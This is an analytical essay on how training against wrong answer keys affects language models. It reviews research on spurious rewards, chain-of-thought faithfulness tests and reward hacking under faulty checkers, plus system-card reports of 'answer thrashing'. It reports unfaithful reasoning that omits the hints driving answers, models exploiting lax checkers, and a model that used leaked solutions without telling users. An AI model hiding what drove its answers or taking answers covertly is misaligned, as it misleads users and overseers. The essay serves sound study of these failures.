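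The two papers' results are closer than the argument between them suggests. Shao and colleagues found that training on a false key instead of a correct one lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 5 points, and Zhu and Kang found a 9-point drop. Accuracy did not collapse in either case, although every answer in the false key was supposed to be wrong. Zhu and Kang's model matched or beat the untrained one when each had a single try at a problem. But when each had several tries, and a problem counted as solved if any try succeeded, the model trained on false answers scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained one, so it had lost some of the range of problems it could solve.

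They also mixed false entries into a sound key. Average accuracy dropped by 1.5 points when 10% of the entries were false and by 9.8 points when all of them were. For a maths key with a few false entries in a hundred, the loss would be small and easy to miss.

The rewards in these runs are the most direct support for Premise 2. A model trained on false answers earned 149% more reward on average than one trained on true answers. Much of this gap existed from the start, because the false answers were chosen to be the ones the model already gave most often. Even so, the result shows how readily RLVR can reinforce mistakes that a model is inclined to make. Zhu and Kang describe a loop of confirmation bias, in which easy rewards for familiar errors leave little reason to explore anything else. The model's word choice also became 9% less varied on a standard measure.

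Random answers did far more harm than the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang replaced each keyed answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The advantage formula suggests why these answers did so much harm, even though a model will rarely hit a random number and inactive entries were found to do little damage. On most problems all sixteen attempts miss and give no training signal, so the entire signal comes from lucky hits, and a single hit among sixteen gets an advantage of 3.87. The model may have been learning to guess numbers. The unlikely text that Yang and colleagues used almost never produced a hit, so it could not have had this effect.

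### What the base model already knows

Even with the mislabelled entries removed, it is strange that training on false answers did not lower a model's accuracy on a single try, and stranger that random rewards improved it. The explanation appears to be what the model could already do before this training.

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code and just wrote down the output it expected. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers in ordinary prose. Shao and colleagues found that training on any of their flawed rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, and accuracy rose too. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" gave much of the same benefit without training, raising accuracy by 15 points.

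Code was not the only source of the gain. When the researchers withheld the reward from any response that used Python, training on false answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500, though a smaller one on harder tests. They suggest that this training also discouraged other bad habits, such as repetition.

Coin flips can have this effect because GRPO, to keep training stable, limits how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to about 20% of its current value. A token with a 1% chance can therefore rise only to 1.2%, while one with a 90% chance can rise to 100%. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit amplifies whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards carry no information. With the limit switched off, the gains from coin flips were no longer reliable. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes such training as mainly changing how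 varied the model's output is. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect any improvement in ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of the starting scores in this kind of research, arguing that a training method should at least beat what a model can do with a few worked examples in its prompt.

Rewarding false answers or rewarding at random mostly had no effect on models from other families, Llama and OLMo, or made them worse. One possible reason the Qwen models improved is that they had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to benchmark problems that leaked into Qwen's earlier training, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internals to find how meaningless rewards bring out memorised answers.

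Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, agree that there was a leak but doubt that it is the main cause. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 21% of the time. It never did so on Operation, a set of logic puzzles, yet training on false answers helped there too.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on incorrect answers |
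|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (mixed reasoning) | 45.2% | 62.7% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 70.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that bad rewards help only on tasks where the model is already strong, meaning that it usually produces a correct answer if it tries several times. Their results do not fit this perfectly. They class both models as strong on a puzzle set called Counterfactual, but training on incorrect answers lowered both scores there, from 17.2% to 12.8% for Qwen and from 86.4% to 83.2% for Llama. Training on correct answers led to higher scores than training on incorrect ones in every row of the table, by a wide margin in most.

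For the claim about rationalisation, a rise in benchmark scores is therefore no evidence that a wrong key was harmless. The model may be learning the false answers to its training problems while also learning a better format or a more reliable style of working, and a benchmark score measures only the combined effect.

### Keys with real mistakes in them

The false answers in these experiments came from the model. Real answer keys contain mistakes made by people. Two studies trained models on such a key and on a corrected version.

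Zhu and Kang took 600 entries from BIRD, where the task is to turn a question in plain English into a database query. The checker runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. They corrected 372 of the 600 entries, with one researcher proposing each correction and a second verifying it. They trained five open models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original entries and on the corrected ones. The models trained on the original entries scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones, on a separate test set that other people had already corrected.

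These were real mistakes by human annotators, and the models were much larger than those in the maths experiments, so this is the best evidence that ordinary errors in a key do damage. However, it doesn't separate the effects of active errors from those of inactive ones. A model that never writes the faulty reference query loses the chance to learn from that entry, and this alone could produce a gap even if the model learned nothing false.

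The second study, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025), examined MedCalc-Bench, in which models calculate clinical risk scores from patient notes. To produce the answers, the benchmark's makers had used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, then short programs to add them up. At least 27% of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case, GPT-4 appears to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the program for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one component twice. An error like that is systematic because it can recur wherever the program runs.

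Ye and colleagues recalculated the answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept those on which at least four of five runs agreed, along with a few near-agreements. They then used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen3-8B on 4,593 problems, one with the original answers and one with the new ones. On 50 cases that physicians had worked out for themselves, both copies started at 28%. Late in training, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4% on these cases, and the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9%. On 887 test cases marked against the recalculated answers, the two copies reached 62.6% and 71.4% respectively.

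These gaps probably overstate the effect of false answers. The 50 cases came from those where the two keys disagreed most. The recalculated answers for the 887 came from the same process as one copy's training answers, so that copy could score higher by reproducing the process's quirks. For 66 of the 887, the correct answer is "not available" because the notes lack the necessary facts. The original key never rewarded that response, so a copy that had learned always to give a number would lose up to 7.4 points from these cases alone.

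The original key agreed with the physicians on only 10 of the 50 cases (20%), but the weaker copy, which was trained on such answers, scored 38.4%. It must have been right on several cases where the key was wrong, so it had not simply learned to reproduce the key's errors. This fits the idea of spillover from correct entries, though some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers in a form that the checker could read.

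### Shorter reasoning

In the maths experiments by Zhu and Kang, models trained with false entries in the answer key wrote responses 5% to 24% shorter than the model trained on a clean key did, and the responses became shorter as the share of false entries rose. On AIME, the average fell from 1,343 tokens with a clean key to 932 with an entirely false one. With 10% false entries, it fell by 76 tokens. If wrong keys taught models to build elaborate cases for false answers, the responses might be expected to grow longer.

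This looks more like learned mistakes, which can be stated in few words, than like rationalisation. But length is a crude measure, since a rationalisation can be a single sentence, and Zhu and Kang did not sort the responses by the kind of argument they contained.

The model could also already reach their false answers through ordinary mistakes, so it had no need to invent a justification. If no ordinary mistake led to the keyed answer, the need would be greater, but the model would seldom give that answer. This kind of training is therefore least likely to reinforce the wrong answers that most need rationalising.

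## How to tell a rationalisation from an honest mistake

The third premise is that training on wrong keys reinforces rationalisations rather than learned mistakes. A rationalisation and a learned mistake can produce the same text, so reading the response is not enough to tell them apart.

### Three conditions

An argument for 53 is a rationalisation if something other than the argument led the model to that answer, but the model presents the argument as its reason. In the counting problem, some cases are easy to classify and others are harder.

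| What the model does | Did something else settle the answer? | Did the written argument produce it? | Does the model present the argument as the reason? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 33 and 20 on the page and forgets the overlap | No | Yes | Yes | Learned mistake |
| Recalls 53, derives 47, puts 53 in the box | Yes | No | No, the argument is for 47 | Memorised answer |
| Recalls 53, then writes "33 + 20 = 53" | Yes | No | Yes | Rationalisation |
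| Expects the key to list 53 and gives that as its reason | No | Yes | Yes | Predicting the key, openly |
| Adds 33 and 20 internally, then writes out the same sum | No | No | Yes | Learned mistake |
| Leans towards 53, so never stops to check the overlap | Partly | Partly | Yes | Borderline |

Sums that a model does internally cause the most trouble in practice. A capable model can add two small numbers before it writes anything, so writing out the sum doesn't change the answer. The written sum is still an accurate account of how the model got its answer, but a test that checks only whether the answer came before the argument will wrongly classify it as rationalisation.

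### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that a different option is right, for example that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Barez and colleagues trace the approach to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong options. Chen and colleagues (2025) put a suggested answer in the prompt and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

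More recent figures vary widely. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. Only 11.8% of these cases had no acknowledgement of the hint in either the model's thinking or its answer. In another 55.4%, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer, so someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases.

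A hint test gives good evidence that something outside the argument influenced the answer, because the researchers put the hint there. It gives much weaker evidence about whether the argument contributed to the answer. Barez and colleagues describe one case where tracing the model's internal computation supplied that evidence. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation containing the value 0.8, apparently calculated on the way to 4. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4, so the case meets all three conditions.

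### Leaving out an influence or inventing a reason

Most hint tests only detect whether a model fails to mention the hint, which doesn't show that it made up the reasons it gave. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a short written account can't list everything that affected an answer, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

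The researchers first reproduced the usual result: when three small models switched to a hinted answer, at least 80% of their responses did not mention the hint. They then sampled up to 128 responses to each question. With a professor's hint, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 hint-following responses, though the other two stayed below 50%. With hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside the options, extra samples barely raised this chance.

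The 90% figure is less reassuring than it looks because a model that mentions the hint in only one response out of ten has an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and a user normally sees one response. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure could be picking out rare honest responses, but argue that this would not explain why the type of hint mattered so much. The model they used to detect mentions was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated two of their other analyses using only responses without hint words, and the conclusions held.

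Their better evidence comes from separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. They took reasoning that was written under a hint but didn't mention it, and attached it to the question without the hint. With the professor's hint, this reasoning alone made the hinted answer more likely, so the hint acted partly through the reasoning. They also did the reverse, adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning. A hint that stated the answer in metadata mostly affected the answer directly, which suggests rationalisation. Marks beside the options acted mostly through the reasoning.

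Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, followed the second route sentence by sentence. They chose 40 problems on which a hint drew a reasoning model towards a wrong answer, and took one response to each that followed the hint without mentioning it. They cut each response off after every sentence and had the model finish each fragment 100 times without the hint. The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually as the fragments got longer, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often marks a model going back to check its work, also appeared 30% less often in hinted responses.

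Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", and it is the borderline case in the table. A wrong key could plausibly have the same effect. If rewards for 53 made the model less likely to write "wait, 15 is on both lists", its argument would really lead to 53, and the only sign of the key's influence would be the missing check.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, and that faithful reasoning need not report every internal computation. They reply that any notable amount of unfaithful reasoning is still dangerous. That may be right for someone deciding whether to trust a model, but an omission is not enough to support premise 3, because the reasoning behind a learned mistake can also leave out what caused it.

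Hint tests are also artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that they usually plant one known cue and look for one expected behaviour. The paper instead searches ordinary responses for unfaithful reasoning and finds many varied cases, including some where the reasoning gives no false cause but leaves out an important part of the decision.

### Asking the question both ways round

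Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models without hints by asking pairs of questions that cannot have the same answer. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200, correctly reasoning that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat is in the Southern. It also answered "no" to the second question 126 times, sometimes arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

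The researchers gave 4,834 such pairs to 15 leading models and one that had only been pretrained, and collected ten responses per question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" across that type of question, and the errors matched that leaning. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. When they collected 100 responses per question for eight of the more faithful models, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

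A model may make an honest mistake because the wording of a question changes which facts it recalls. In about half of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the stated facts changed but the line of argument did not. Arcuschin and colleagues think these changes are too convenient to be accidental, but they have not shown whether the answer or the facts came first. The 18% of pairs in which only the argument changed, again for a typical model, are stronger evidence of rationalisation.

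The counting problem can be paired with the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. The correct answer is 100 − 47 = 53. A model that has learned to double-count should get 100 − 53 = 47. A model that got 53 for the original question some other way has no reason to double-count here, and may correctly answer 53. Its two answers would then add up to 106, although there are only 100 numbers. A memorised answer could produce the same inconsistency, so the arguments need to be compared too. If the model counts 15 twice in one response and once in the other, it is changing its argument to suit the answer.

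Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for plainly illogical steps in correct solutions to Putnam problems, a set of hard university competition questions. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example, claimed a "careful examination of the constraints", and drew a conclusion about infinitely many cases. The model called this step invalid when asked about it in a new conversation. When the researchers had models try such problems again, illogical shortcuts appeared in 65% of the new solutions, compared with 18.8% overall, so these were not just occasional slips.

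Researchers could ask the same question of a model trained on the false answer of 53. If it rejects double-counting in a new conversation but keeps using it on the problem with the flawed key, it has not simply come to believe that double-counting is right. This still doesn't prove that it is rationalising, because finding an error is often easier than avoiding one.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

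Other tests alter the model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably wasn't producing it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) reports experiments that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with meaningless filler. The results varied considerably between tasks. Reasoning mattered most on two sets of algebra and logic questions, perhaps because the models could not do them without writing out the steps.

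Suppose someone changes "33 multiples of 3" to "30 multiples of 3" in the model's working. A model that is adding the written numbers should now answer 50. If it still answers 53, its answer did not come from the written sum. However, it may have done the sum internally beforehand, or detected the change and corrected it without writing the correction down.

An edit can also fail to change the answer because it doesn't fit the text. In scenarios where a model was considering blackmail, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences expressing doubt or caution had little effect on its decision. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. An answer that stays the same after a poorly fitting edit is therefore weak evidence that the argument had no influence on it.

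Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used cutting to study what RLVR does to reasoning. They stopped a model's reasoning after each token and measured the probability of its eventual answer. If *p_k* is that probability after *k* of *T* tokens, then

causal importance = average over all *k* of the distance between *p_k* and *p_T*

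where the distance is a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A score near zero means that the model was about as likely to give its answer at the start as at the end.

They also tested whether someone else could follow the reasoning. They removed the answer and had another model work it out from the reasoning twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passed if both attempts agreed. On the counting problem, a reader given only "33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5" would probably say 53, while one who also saw the question might subtract the overlap and say 47. The reasoning would then fail, whether it was an honest mistake or a rationalisation.

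Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with correct checkers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and clarity on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Where both scores ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. So RLVR can leave written reasoning with little effect on the answer, even when all the rewards are correct. Such reasoning isn't necessarily a rationalisation, because the model may have solved the problem correctly before it began to write.

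Two studies applied similar tests to models trained with faulty checkers, the closest available setting to an answer key with systematic errors. In one experiment from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), Wang, Joshi and colleagues used a checker that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. They cut off the model's reasoning at several points, made it answer, and measured how early it could earn the reward. Models that had learned to exploit the checker could earn it unusually early. But one of them worked normally towards 115,200 and then answered −115,200. Its response contained no argument for the minus sign, so this resembles a memorised answer more than a rationalisation.

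*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a checker that accepted any multiple of 5 as well as the correct answer, and tried to detect shortcuts by measuring how soon the model became sure of its answer. On maths problems, this test had an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, of 0.91, compared with 0.60 for a model that read the reasoning. However, the study labelled a response as a shortcut whenever the faulty checker accepted it and a correct one did not, so an honest mistake that led to the answer 50 would get the same label as an invented argument for 50.

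### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small program trained to predict something about a model from the numbers the model computes as it runs. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to recognise what they call motivated reasoning. They asked three small models questions with hints and compared each response with the model's answer to the same question without a hint. A response was "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer, "resistant" if it kept its own, and "aligned" if it would have given the hinted answer anyway. They removed responses that mentioned a hint attributed to an expert or contained in metadata.

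The main task was to separate motivated responses from aligned ones, which also end in the hinted answer. Probes that read the model just before it began to write did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the full reasoning, and probes that read the model at the end did better. In a harder version that included resistant responses, the early probes ranked a random motivated response above a random response of another kind 65% to 82% of the time, where chance is 50%.

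In one setting, a probe recovered the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning, near-chance accuracy in the middle, and 95% accuracy near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it settles on an answer, even though its reasoning never mentions the hint.

This is good evidence that something about the eventual answer is present before the argument, but weaker evidence that the argument doesn't affect the answer, because nudged reasoning would also count as motivated. The early probes may also be detecting uncertainty, since a model that is unsure of an answer is easier to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not establish which features their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the behaviour.

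*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, which reads answers from models before they reason, finds that models commit to an answer early mainly when they are right, so early commitment is not a sign of error. Interpretability tools do not always help. In *Would this change your answer?*, they were no better than reading the transcript at predicting more varied behaviour in Qwen3-8B. A planted hint of a known type is probably much easier to detect.

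### Models trained on wrong keys

No published study appears to have used these tests to look for rationalisation in a language model trained against a flawed answer key. Yang and colleagues report accuracy, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports accuracy and response length, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* examines models' internals, but for memorised answers.

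The tests would need some adapting because the question contains no hint to remove. Researchers could instead train two copies of a model, the first with a key that lists 47 and the second with a key that lists 53, but otherwise identically. If the copies gave different answers, the key would be the cause. The researchers could then edit the second copy's working, ask it the partner question, and ask its opinion of double-counting in a new conversation.

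They would also need a known rationalisation to check that their tests work. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one way to make one. The researchers put the answer in the prompt, asked for plausible reasoning that led to it, and trained a model to respond with reasoning originally written without the answer in view. The copy trained on 47 is just as important, because Yu and colleagues found that reasoning often lost its causal importance even under correct rewards. Without that comparison, an ordinary effect of RLVR could be mistaken for an effect of the wrong key.

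## Memorised wrong answers that contradict the reasoning

The most direct evidence of what a wrong answer key does to a frontier model comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model in February 2026. It describes a problem about the area of a triangle. The true area was 24 cm², but the key listed 48, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48.

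### The triangle problem

In the published excerpts, the model reaches the equation −½S = −12, where S is the area. It correctly finds that S is 24, then writes 48. It remarks "I keep writing 48 by accident", corrects the answer to 24 and writes 48 again. It later writes in capital letters and suggests that a demon has possessed it. In its last derivation, it multiplies both sides by −2 and gets 24, then puts 48 in the box on the next line.

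Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". Staff found it while reviewing training data, often on problems where the answer key was wrong, and did not see it in ordinary pilot use of the model.

Two methods of examining the model's internal activity suggested that it had memorised 48. An attribution graph, which traces the internal causes of an output, linked the written "48" to a "say 48" feature, a pattern of activity that promotes that number. The feature was already active while the model was reading the problem. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Given the activity at one token of the problem statement, the oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Such descriptions can be wrong, but this one agrees with the attribution graph.

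Something other than the argument had determined the answer of 48, and the argument did not produce it. That meets two of the three conditions for a rationalisation. The third is missing, because the model never gave a reason why the area should be 48. The closest it came was a tick beside "S = 48" early on. It could easily have written a smooth justification by changing −½S to −¼S, which would have led to 48, and a checker that reads only the boxed answer would have rewarded that response just as much. Instead, the derivation stayed correct and kept contradicting the keyed answer.

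But the response is not entirely faithful. It accurately reports how the model got 24 but attributes 48 to an accident and a demon. The model could detect that its output contradicted its working without being able to identify the cause.

Anthropic does not explain how the model first came to answer 48. The true area is exactly half that. Forgetting to halve when calculating a triangle's area is an easy mistake, and it could explain both the error in the key and the first attempts that matched it.

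The error may have stayed in the answer and not spread to the method because other problems were keyed correctly. A model that solved equations wrongly would lose rewards on those problems, but it loses none by memorising 48 as the answer to this one. An isolated wrong entry in the answer key for a well-practised subject should therefore tend to produce a memorised answer.

### Other causes of thrashing

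In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview corrected Anthropic's earlier explanation of thrashing, which had blamed wrong answer keys. Anthropic had since seen thrashing in other situations, including on variable names in code, where the model would try to write one name, write another, notice the mistake, and fail again. Anthropic concluded that memorised sequences of any kind can cause thrashing.

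Thrashing therefore doesn't prove that the key was wrong. The correction doesn't undermine the triangle case, where Anthropic knew the keyed answer was false and could trace the output to a memorised number. But it leaves it unclear how many of the other episodes had the same cause, since Anthropic had said only that wrong keys were "often" involved.

In most of the Mythos Preview cases, the model eventually recovered and gave the response it intended. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty response, such as a blank list. The triangle response, in which the model gave the memorised answer, may therefore be an extreme example.

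Signs of strain inside the model are no better as a test for wrong keys. In Opus 4.6, a feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but it was also active in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. In Mythos Preview, internal activity associated with words such as "stubborn" and "outraged", averaged over 40 episodes, rose when the model first wrote the wrong thing and fell when it recovered. This activity indicates conflict, and a model that defended a false answer smoothly might not show it.

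### What a conspicuous failure can miss

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts, and that it was about 70% less common when training Mythos Preview than when training Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%.

These rates are far lower than the error rates that auditors have found in answer keys. If just 1% of training transcripts came from problems with a wrong keyed answer, and wrong keys caused every episode of thrashing, only about 3% of the transcripts from those problems would contain thrashing in Opus 4.6, and about 1% in Mythos Preview. Anthropic has not published the error rate of its own keys, so the 1% figure is only an illustration, but the calculation suggests that models usually respond to a wrong key in a less conspicuous way.

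A reviewer will easily notice a page of capital letters about a demon, but may miss a short derivation that slips from −½ to −¼, because it looks like any other solution. If the reviewer checks the answer against the same wrong key, it will also appear correct. The triangle case is therefore good evidence that a wrong key can leave reasoning intact, but only weak evidence of how often this happens. Researchers could learn more by tracing ordinary-looking responses to problems with known wrong keys and checking whether a memorised answer is active before the reasoning starts.

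Anthropic's later reports on behaviour during training measure related things instead of thrashing itself. In the June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company described bursts of frustration and was still uncertain of their root cause. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that responses that reversed their answer at least ten times never exceeded 4% of the sampled transcripts. In one of them, the model changed its mind 30 times between 1/3 and 2/5 on a probability problem. It was undecided because it had found a defensible case for each answer, whereas the algebra on the triangle problem supported only 24.

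In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic estimated that broken or impossible tasks caused only about 1% of the distress that models expressed in training. The rest arose on tasks that were hard or hard to verify. Wrong keys may have become rare by then, or may seldom have caused a visible struggle. Some of the "hard" tasks may also have had wrong keys that nobody had detected.

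The same system card describes a test in which Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions were still somewhere in the project's files, for example in an earlier version of the code. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Unlike memorised wrong answers, these solutions were correct and the model could read them as it worked, but the result still shows that a model can take an answer from elsewhere and give the user no sign of it.

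### False answers in smaller models

Controlled experiments can measure how readily models learn false answers, which a single transcript cannot. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths, science and graph puzzles. Most runs used 2,048 problems. For each model, they kept only problems it solved one to fifteen times in sixteen attempts.

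To corrupt an entry, they sampled 96 responses from the model and used the most common wrong answer as the key. These were active wrong keys, and unlike those of Yang and colleagues, they stayed fixed during training, as a real answer key does.

When up to 30% of the answer key's entries were wrong, most models did about as well on test problems as with a clean key. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the entries wrong, but their performance on graph puzzles fell once half were wrong. Llama's performance in maths and science also fell at that point.

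Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training, in which the Qwen models had seen much more mathematics. The 70% figure may also make Qwen look better than it should. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if their checker rejected it, and similar checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. This left correct answers among the supposedly false ones in the experiment by Shao and colleagues, and could have done so here.

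Models usually earned lower rewards during training as the share of wrong answers in the key rose, because they matched false answers less readily than true ones. Llama's rewards in maths were nearly identical whatever the share, so it learned false answers almost as fast as true ones. It still solved new problems less well when half or more of the key was wrong.

Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation. But the false answers were Llama's own most common mistakes, so a model can get the reward either by memorising the wrong answers or by making the same mistakes more reliably. Learning the mistakes would make it perform worse on new problems, though memorising answers would also leave it with less that it could use elsewhere.

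### Whether the reasoning supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 judge how well the models' reasoning supported their answers, using sixteen responses to each of eight problems at several points in training. In maths, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did. Llama also reached its maximum reward far sooner. Trained on eight maths problems, it came within 1% of the maximum after 55 updates and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. The smallest maths-specialised Qwen model took 302 updates and gained 29.7 points.

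These eight-problem runs used correct keys, so wrong keys did not cause the poor match between Llama's reasoning and its answers. Rahman and colleagues use this mismatch to explain why Llama did poorly with wrong keys in other runs. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. They also compared versions of Llama under what they call weak supervision, which covers wrong keys, very small training sets and rewards with no key. Reasoning and answers matched better in versions first trained on written-out reasoning, but the discussion does not separate responses to wrongly keyed problems from the rest.

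For the measure they call "faithfulness", the judge assessed whether the reasoning made a coherent case for the answer, even if the answer was wrong. Faithfulness usually means that the reasoning produced the answer. On the counting problem, a response that derives 47 and boxes 53 would fail. "33 + 20 = 53" would pass, and so might a paragraph arguing that 15 should count twice. The measure can therefore detect a memorised answer that contradicts the working, but it would rate a fluent rationalisation as highly as honest work. If wrong keys did teach models to rationalise, this score could rise.

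One of their examples shows the same contradiction as the triangle problem, though less dramatically. Training used no answer key and rewarded the model for matching the most common answer among its own attempts. After 846 updates, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then put 0 in the answer box. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again boxed 0. Because all its attempts ended in 0, they all earned the full reward.

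The model had learned to give one answer to everything, so it had not memorised a particular entry. But it resembles the model that worked towards 115,200 and answered −115,200 under a faulty checker. In both cases the reward changed the answer but left a sensible derivation in place, with no argument connecting the two. The published excerpts from Qwen contain no comment on the mismatch, so a model's reasoning can contradict its answer without thrashing. A reader can catch the contradiction only by following the working.

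### Answers that arrive without a derivation

A model can also give a remembered answer when its working hasn't led to any answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied responses that reach the correct answer by unsound reasoning. They define a "miracle step" as a sudden jump to a correct result that nothing before it justifies. The answer keys in this study were correct, so its setting is related to training on flawed keys but not the same.

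Four annotators examined solutions by a Qwen3-4B model trained with rewards for final answers only. They sorted the 131 flaws they found into six kinds and counted 21 miracle steps. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero.

In one example, the model must find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tries two simple pairs, and both fail. It then writes down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without explanation, and checks it only for n = 1. When it tries to prove that no other pair works, an algebra mistake makes its own answer appear to fail, but it still concludes that this answer must be the only solution.

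That last argument is closer to a rationalisation than anything in the triangle response. The model presents it as a proof, but it cannot have produced the answer, because the answer came first and the argument as written counts against it. The pair could have come from memory, or it could have been a lucky third guess.

To test whether the model had memorised answers, Mang and colleagues had it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. With so few miracle steps, the gap is weak evidence at best. The overall rates were also high, between 33% and 73% on the four benchmarks. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer only about 6% of the time.

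Mang and colleagues consider memorisation from earlier training a likely contributor, but some of their data suggest informed guessing instead. For an AIME question with the answer 809, the candidate answers included 1012, 675, 506 and 404. These are close to a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of 2024, the upper limit in the question, and 809 is close to two-fifths of it, so the model may have been trying simple fractions. Either way, the model had a likely answer before deriving one, and training that rewards only final answers reinforces this shortcut as much as a real solution.

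More capable models also use faulty reasoning to reach their answers, though less often. They were tested on 32 questions for which every correct answer from the small model had rested on faulty reasoning. Annotators found such reasoning behind 4 of 29 answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, counting all six kinds of flaw.

A model could memorise a false answer in the same way. If a wrong key has circulated online with its question, the model may have seen the false answer before RLVR begins, and can then produce it without making the mistake behind it. That would make the entry active even when no ordinary mistake leads to the keyed answer, and in those cases the model would most need to invent an argument.

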